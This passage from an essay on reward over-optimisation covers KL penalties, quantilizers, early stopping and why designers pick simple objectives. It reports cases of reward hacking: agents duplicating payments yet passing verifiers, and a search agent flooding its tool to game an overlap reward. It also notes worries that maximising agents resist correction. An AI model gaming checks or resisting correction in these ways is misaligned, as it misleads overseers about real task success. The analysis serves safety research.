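Letting the chatbot move further from its starting behaviour helps until the KL divergence reaches K = ln(pM). Beyond that, the comparisons contain no more information to use, and extra optimisation risks exploiting errors. If every answer is relevant, 3,000 comparisons support a KL divergence of about 8, and 300,000 support about 12.6. A hundred times as much data therefore raises the limit on the gain by only about 25%.

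In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, formulas of this kind accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in results. As in the 2022 study, the gold model's judgments counted as correct by definition, so these experiments don't measure harm from human raters' own mistakes. In the rubric experiment at Scale AI, answers met more criteria while their overall quality fell, which suggests that such harm can be substantial.

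### KL penalties and heavy-tailed errors

The KL penalty is the most common safeguard against over-optimisation in RLHF. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, and the chatbot scored no higher at a given KL divergence with the penalty than without it. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

KL divergence is also an imperfect measure of how strongly a system has optimised. Reinforcement learning produced a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement. A system can drift in ways that don't affect the reward, and a small but well-targeted change can alter its behaviour a lot.

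Whether the penalty works depends on how common very large errors are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that weakening the penalty can lead to arbitrarily high true utility if the errors are light-tailed, meaning that very large ones are extremely rare. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies get arbitrarily high proxy reward even though they are no more useful than the starting model.

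Suppose the chance that the reward model overrates an answer by at least x points is 1/x². The starting model then gives an answer overrated by a million points once in a trillion times. Now consider a chatbot that gives such an answer once in a thousand times and otherwise behaves exactly like the starting model. Its average proxy reward rises by at least 1,000 points. Its KL divergence is only

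$$0.001\,\ln\frac{0.001}{10^{-12}} + 0.999\,\ln\frac{0.999}{1-10^{-12}} \approx 0.02$$

A penalty would need to be about 50,000 points per unit of KL divergence to cancel the gain, and there are even larger errors to exploit. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point, a KL divergence of 0.02 could raise the average error by at most √(2 × 0.02), or 0.2 points. Aouad and colleagues use the same inequality to bound gains in true reward.

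Kwa and colleagues searched for extreme scores in existing reward models, and their results were consistent with light tails, which is good news for ordinary RLHF. But heavy-tailed quantities are common in the world, and Kwa and colleagues warn that future rewards may have heavy-tailed errors. A reward based on an agent's trading profits, for example, could include a bug that credits the agent with a billion dollars.

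### Quantilizers

In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction q of options, ranked by proxy score, rather than taking the highest-scoring one. In the version described here, a trusted source, such as a record of what people did, determines how common each option is.

If human signallers at the railway junction send both trains straight 60% of the time and cause a crash once in 100,000 decisions, the agent still wrongly ranks the crash first.

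| Rule | Both straight | One train turns | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the signallers | 60% | 39.999% | 0.001% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 99.998% | 0% | 0.002% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 99.99% | 0% | 0.01% |
| Maximise the proxy | 0% | 0% | 100% |

With q at 0.5, the top half of the signallers' decisions contains all those that cause crashes, plus decisions to send both trains straight. The agent therefore almost always makes the best choice, and a crash is only twice as likely as with human signallers. Lowering q to 0.1 brings no further benefit here and makes a crash ten times as likely as with human signallers.

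A quantilizer can't make any outcome more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted source. This limit also protects against heavy-tailed errors. If q is 0.1, an answer the trusted source gives once in a trillion times can become at most ten times as common, however high its score. A KL penalty doesn't guarantee such a limit.

The same limit applies to good outcomes. If signallers discover a brilliant routing once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q at 0.1 will use it at most once in 100,000. Small risks add up over many decisions. At 1,000 decisions a day, the signallers would cause a crash about every 100 days, and this quantilizer could cause one about every ten days. If an agent applies q = 0.5 separately to each of 100 linked steps, a harmful sequence could become up to 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely, so the guarantee is worthless unless the agent applies q to the whole plan.

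Cross and colleagues recommend designs of this kind partly because such a system may be easier to correct. They fear that an agent trying to maximise its objective would resist people's attempts to change it.

### Stopping early and changing the proxy

A designer can also optimise a proxy until things start to get worse, then stop and look for a better proxy. Neth calls this "chill optimization". The designer only has to notice whether true utility is rising or falling, not measure it. In the example of happiness and beauty, stopping when the spare resources run out gives a utility of 6.58, close to the maximum of 6.64.

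The decline may be hard to notice. Neth points out that harm can appear long after its cause, and that true utility can fall for reasons unrelated to the optimisation. The decline can also be sudden, as in experiments described by Skalse and colleagues, where the proxy and true rewards rose together until the true reward collapsed. If the system is already in use by then, stopping may come too late, and it is possible only if the system lets people switch it off.

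Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose preventing the decline instead. If the agent must leave every omitted attribute unchanged, it can't sacrifice those attributes to raise the proxy. The designer can also update the proxy regularly as people's priorities change. In their model, combining the two methods leads to the best possible state if the proxy always includes the attributes that currently add the most and the least value per unit of resources.

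Neth objects that this assumes the original problem is already solved. An agent can hold beauty constant only if it can measure it, and the designer can choose the next proxy only by knowing how much each attribute currently matters. A designer who knew all that would have little need for a proxy. The approach is more realistic if people can judge the results occasionally but not at every step. A taxi company can't ask pedestrians about each manoeuvre, but it can survey them every month and change the reward if they feel less safe.

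## Why designers choose simple objectives, and when that is sound

A taxi company wouldn't need to survey pedestrians every month if it could write everything they value into the reward from the start. If designers really leave values out to keep the objective tractable, then the available methods partly determine which human values AI systems serve, and better methods should bring in values that are now missing.

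### How methods limit what designers represent

Some methods work only with objectives of a particular form. *UI-Mate* (2026), which describes training agents to operate graphical interfaces, requires each practice task to come with a program R that checks the result. The program has to give 0 in the task's starting state E₀ and 1 in a finished example E*:

$$R(E_0)=0,\qquad R(E^*)=1$$

Booking a flight can meet this condition, but helping someone decide whether to take the trip can't, because nobody can describe the finished state beforehand.

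The training algorithm also affects which checkable tasks designers keep. A group of answers that all pass or all fail provides no training signal, so practitioners routinely discard tasks that a model always or never passes, according to *Ignorance or Incompetence?* (2026). This saves computing time but may remove tasks where failures are rare and serious. If a model answers a medical question safely 999 times in 1,000, a group of 16 answers has only a 1.6% chance of containing a failure, so the filter would probably discard the question as solved.

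Designers also choose simple objectives to meet the conditions of a theorem. Shi and Knox's guarantee, for example, requires a linear reward. The need for fast computation also favors simple objectives, and Abel and Ho consider it more important in the history of rewards than what rewards can express.

The choice of objective also depends on what data exist. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) observe that a model's inputs and the outcomes it predicts often depend on which data developers happen to be able to get. A missed court hearing leaves a record, for example, but the harm that a week in jail does to a defendant's family usually doesn't.

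When researchers reuse a benchmark, their projects have the same omissions. AppWorld, for example, tests agents on tasks in simulated apps. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) describes six runs that duplicated an action, in tasks involving payments or song queues. All six passed the same tests as the correct runs, so three training methods that base their rewards entirely on those tests would give them full reward. The tests rejected 43 runs with one wrong detail, such as the amount or the recipient, but did not check whether the agent had repeated a correct action.

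### Designers who gave their reasons

All of this shows that tractability could cause omissions. Designers who wrote down why they chose a simple form provide more direct evidence.

In 1937 the economist Paul Samuelson published the model that made exponential discounting standard in economics. According to Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, Samuelson was mainly trying to measure utility and needed a way to compare satisfactions at different dates. He assumed a constant discount rate "for simplicity" and "in the first instance", but did not relax the assumption later in his paper. Near the end, he called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise a discounted sum of this kind.

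Economists before Samuelson explained choices over time by several separate motives. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) describes John Rae's 1834 list, which included the wish to leave something to one's heirs, self-restraint, the uncertainty of life and the excitement of immediate pleasure. Samuelson's model combined these motives into one discount rate. Frederick and colleagues conclude that the model became dominant largely because it was simple and resembled the formula for compound interest. Tjalling Koopmans derived it from axioms in 1960, which made it seem better founded, but he didn't claim it was psychologically realistic.

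Researchers have since found that nearly every assumption in the model fails in at least some situations. One assumption implies that your preference between Italian and Thai food tonight can't depend on whether you had Italian last night. People who depart from the model often don't regard their choices as mistakes.

Discounting at a constant rate has an advantage besides making the mathematics easier. Samuelson noticed that someone who discounts this way will still agree with their original plan when they reconsider it later.

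Control engineers have been more open about the compromise. Suppose a controller has to stop a taxi at a line. Let x be the taxi's distance from the line and u the correction the controller makes. The standard method minimises

$$V=\int \big(q\,x^2+r\,u^2\big)\,dt$$

where q and r set how much errors and effort cost. If the correction sets the taxi's speed directly, the best rule is simply u = −√(q/r) × x. Computers can find the corresponding rule for systems with many variables.

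In the chapter *Linear, Quadratic Optimum Control* of the 1986 textbook *Control System Design*, Bernard Friedland concedes that the quadratic cost is "rarely the true design objective". Designers often can't express the true objective mathematically, and when they can, the resulting problem is usually nearly impossible to solve. The quadratic cost is clearly flawed in this example because it squares the error, and so gives the same penalty to a taxi that stops a metre past the line, on a pedestrian crossing, as to one that stops a metre short.

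Friedland's advice makes such flaws less harmful. The engineer tries a dozen or more combinations of weights, simulates the resulting controllers and keeps the one that comes closest to the real aim. The quadratic cost only generates the candidates, so the engineer can still take the pedestrian crossing into account when choosing among them.

In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a guide to training language models on one or a few graphics processors, Verma (2026) advises readers to make a task verifiable if they possibly can, and says that most of the guide's own tasks "were chosen, in part, because they could be". A program that checks answers takes few resources to run, gives consistent results, and makes failed training easier to diagnose. But Verma was choosing tasks partly to suit the objective, so values that a program can't check were excluded before anyone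 wrote a reward.

These examples don't show how often designers choose simple objectives for tractability, since designers who explain their compromises in print may be unusual. A change in methods provides another kind of evidence. Training with verifiable rewards often focused on mathematics and coding until researchers used rubrics to extend it to open-ended tasks, as Plesner and colleagues describe. Good medical answers mattered just as much before this change, so the new method is the most likely reason developers began to reward them this way.

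### Other reasons for an omission

The content company described earlier may have left the community's well-being out of its objective because well-being is hard to measure, or because the company cares more about revenue. We could test which by giving the company a free and accurate measure of well-being. If the company added it to the objective, the difficulty of measurement was probably the reason; otherwise, revenue would be the better explanation.

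In practice the two are hard to separate, because companies influence which data exist. Clicks are easy to count partly because companies built systems to count them. Selbst and colleagues also cite histories of the Model T and the electric refrigerator in which powerful interests, not technical merit, determined which design won. Those histories concern products, so we can't infer from them how often commercial aims decide what goes into an AI system's objective.

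Some faults have little to do with tractability. Most of the driving rewards in the 2021 audit ranked crashing above staying parked, though a larger crash penalty would have been just as easy to compute. Some designers may have kept the penalty small to help the system learn, or perhaps nobody had worked out what the numbers implied.

Moral disagreement can also keep a value out of an objective, even when everyone has the same data. A well-known example is the dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Selbst and colleagues recount that ProPublica journalists called it unfair because its error rates differed between groups, while its maker, Northpointe, called it fair because it was equally accurate for each group.

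An invented example shows how both can be true. Two groups each have 100 defendants, and 50 in the first group and 20 in the second will reoffend. In each group, a score flags 80% of the people who will reoffend, and 80% of the people it flags do reoffend.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged correctly | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged wrongly | 10 | 4 |
| Share of non-reoffenders flagged | 20% | 5% |

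A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but people who won't reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged if they are in the first group. More data wouldn't settle which measure of fairness should count.

### Moral theories that suit reinforcement learning

If methods influence which values get represented, they may also favour some moral theories over others. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, makes this argument in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), where he questions whether engineers can solve the technical problem first and add whatever values they like later. A reinforcement learning agent maximises reward over time under uncertainty, so it is probably easier to align with a moral theory that has the same structure, such as act utilitarianism, which tells people to choose whatever action produces the most happiness.

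Gabriel finds it less obvious how to represent theories that require only enough of a good, or theories based on rights. A right protects an individual even when violating it would produce a better total. Suppose a taxi loses 1 point for each promise it breaks. It has promised to wait for Ana, but if it leaves now, it can keep its promises to Ben and Carol. It would lose 1 point by leaving and 2 by waiting, so it leaves. Raising the penalty to 1,000 points per promise doesn't change this. Someone who thinks Ana has a right to the taxi may object that it shouldn't break its promise to her in order to keep the other two.

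The designer could forbid leaving instead. Gabriel calls constraints perhaps the most promising approach, but notes that someone has to specify them fully in advance and that systems tend to respect them only approximately.

Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, goes further and argues that reinforcement learning implicitly brings in "a brute form of hedonistic act utilitarianism". This seems too strong. Reinforcement learning requires the agent to maximise a sum of rewards, but a designer can attach those rewards to honesty or obedience as easily as to pleasure. A reward function also need not specify whose happiness counts or give everyone's happiness equal weight, as utilitarianism does.

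One difficulty that Gabriel described has eased since 2020. He wrote that Kantian and contractualist theories require an agent to understand what a reason is, which was well beyond most systems at the time. Language models can now discuss reasons at length, and Anthropic found in experiments that training a model on ethical reasoning changed how it behaved.

Researchers' habits probably influence the choice of objective, as well as the mathematics. The review *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) links consequentialism's success in machine learning to its history in economics and to the popularity of utility functions and reinforcement learning. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, say that the turn to reinforcement learning has sidelined philosophical work that used to be more central to machine ethics.

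### The formalism trap and value capture

Selbst and colleagues use the term "formalism trap" for the failure to account for the full meaning of a social concept such as fairness, which a formula can't settle. They give three reasons why formulas fall short:

- Fairness can depend on procedure. In the United States, firing someone because of their race is illegal, while firing the same person for another reason may be legal, even though the outcome is identical.
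- It depends on context. A wrong rejection matters more in a final hiring decision than a wrong acceptance at an early stage, when an interview can still correct it.
- People contest it. Courts, legislatures and campaigners change what counts as discrimination, and writing one definition into code takes a side.

They also warn that developers may redefine fairness as something a computer can solve and then consider the problem solved. Spizzirri similarly worries about what he calls closure, the point when people stop revising a specification in response to its effects. He imagines an assistant that must get consent, defined as explicit approval, before it does anything important. Over time, its users come to trust it so much that they approve things they would once have refused. The assistant still follows the rule, but the rule no longer protects what its designers cared about. Spizzirri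 objects to fixed specifications but accepts ones that people keep revising.

A simple measure can also change what people want, which the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture. Someone with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified, usually numerical version of them, and starts to reason mainly in terms of that version. For example, a person might buy a step counter to become healthier and end up caring mainly about the step count.

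Selbst and colleagues raise a similar possibility in courts. They list seven purposes of punishment, including deterrence and rehabilitation, but a risk score used in sentencing estimates only how likely someone is to reoffend. Judges who use the score may start to give more weight to keeping dangerous people locked up. Selbst and colleagues ask for more research on when this happens.

Value capture would make a proxy harder to test. Suppose a taxi app shows riders a smoothness score after every trip, and they begin to care about the score itself. Their stated preferences will then match the proxy more closely each year, even if the rides are no better.

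### The case for simple objectives

Simple models sometimes predict better than complicated ones. In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes reviewed what he called improper linear models, whose weights are not fitted to the outcome. One version puts the variables on a common scale and adds them with equal weights. Dawes compared its predictions with those of human judges and of models with fitted weights, tested on new cases. The figures are correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

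| What they predicted | Average human judge | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether patients had neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights did better than the judges every time and better than the fitted weights twice. Weights fitted to a small sample partly reflect chance patterns in it, a problem equal weights avoid because they aren't fitted to the data. The psychiatric data covered 861 patients, which was probably enough for fitting to help.

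These results support using simple weights for prediction when data are scarce. They give less support for strongly optimising a simple objective, because a few extreme errors barely affect a correlation but can determine which option an optimiser selects.

Adding more values can also make an objective worse. Verma trained a search agent on a weighted sum of correctness and good habits, such as basing answers on retrieved text and avoiding redundant searches. The habits improved, but fewer answers were exactly right. Rewarding only overlap with the correct answer didn't work either, because the agent flooded its search tool with requests. The version that worked rewarded good habits only to the extent that the answer was right.

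People can inspect a simple objective and argue about it. Anyone who knows a taxi's rewards for arriving, parking and crashing can calculate how many crashes those rewards allow. COMPAS had faults, but journalists could compare its scores with what defendants later did, whereas a judge's unrecorded reasoning is harder to check. Designers can also prove results about simple objectives, which can show in advance where a method will fail.

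Encoding every human value may be infeasible for any method. Aran Nayebi proved lower bounds for a setting where N agents, human or artificial, exchange messages until they approximately agree on M objectives. Even if they are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power, in the worst case they need at least on the order of

$$M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)$$

bits, where ε is the error they will accept. For two agents, 1,000 objectives and an error of 0.01, this is about 27,000 bits if we ignore constant factors, or roughly a page of text. That is easily affordable. The problem is that what people want may differ from one situation to the next, and 30 yes-or-no facts are enough to describe over a billion situations. For agents with limited computing power that learn by sampling, the cost can grow exponentially with the number of situations if rare events matter.

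These bounds describe worst cases. People's preferences about similar situations are usually related, and a language model may already have learned a lot about those preferences from text, so the designer doesn't have to collect all the information from scratch. The bounds are therefore better evidence against trying to cover every case exactly than against including many values.

Nayebi recommends choosing a small set of values for each setting. A coding assistant, for example, has to write working code but doesn't have to settle questions in moral philosophy. He proposes corrigibility as a more general target, meaning that a system accepts correction and shutdown. His version uses five separate objectives in strict order of priority, with the task last, because, as he proves, a single unconstrained reward can't guarantee corrigibility.

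### Deciding how simple an objective can be

A designer can start by listing the values an objective omits, then ask four questions about them:

1. How strongly will the system optimise the objective? Ranking five routes gives errors few chances to matter, while training over millions of trips gives them many.
2. Can people notice a mistake and reverse it?
3. Who bears the cost of the omitted values? Riders can complain or change companies, but pedestrians can't opt out of meeting the taxi.
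4. What would a richer objective cost, including extra data, slower training and new terms to exploit?

The answers differ between uses:

| | Ranking five routes for a rider | Training a taxi to drive | Scoring defendants for release before trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of optimisation | Weak | Strong | Weak |
| Reversing a mistake | Easy on the next trip | Impossible after a serious injury | Impossible after weeks in jail |
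| Who bears the omissions | The rider | Mostly people outside the car | Defendants and their families |
| Cost of a richer objective | Low, with little to gain | High, but worth paying for injuries | Unclear, because people dispute what is fair |
| Reasonable choice | A weighted sum | Limits on harm, and a weighted sum for the rest | A judge's decision, perhaps with no score at all |

Route ranking is a narrow task of the kind for which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept learned rewards, because people are willing to trade one value against another in such tasks. The taxi's designer can keep simple weights for price and comfort and concentrate on injuries, which are irreversible and often happen to people who never agreed to the ride. For the court, weak optimisation doesn't make a simple score safe, because a single wrong score can keep someone in jail. Selbst and colleagues advise developers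 to consider whether to build such a system at all.

Sometimes a richer objective is necessary but impractical. The designer can then reduce the risk of using a simpler one by optimising it less strongly, or by using the system only where people can correct its mistakes. For example, until a company can measure how its taxis affect pedestrians, it can run a few of them slowly on a few streets.
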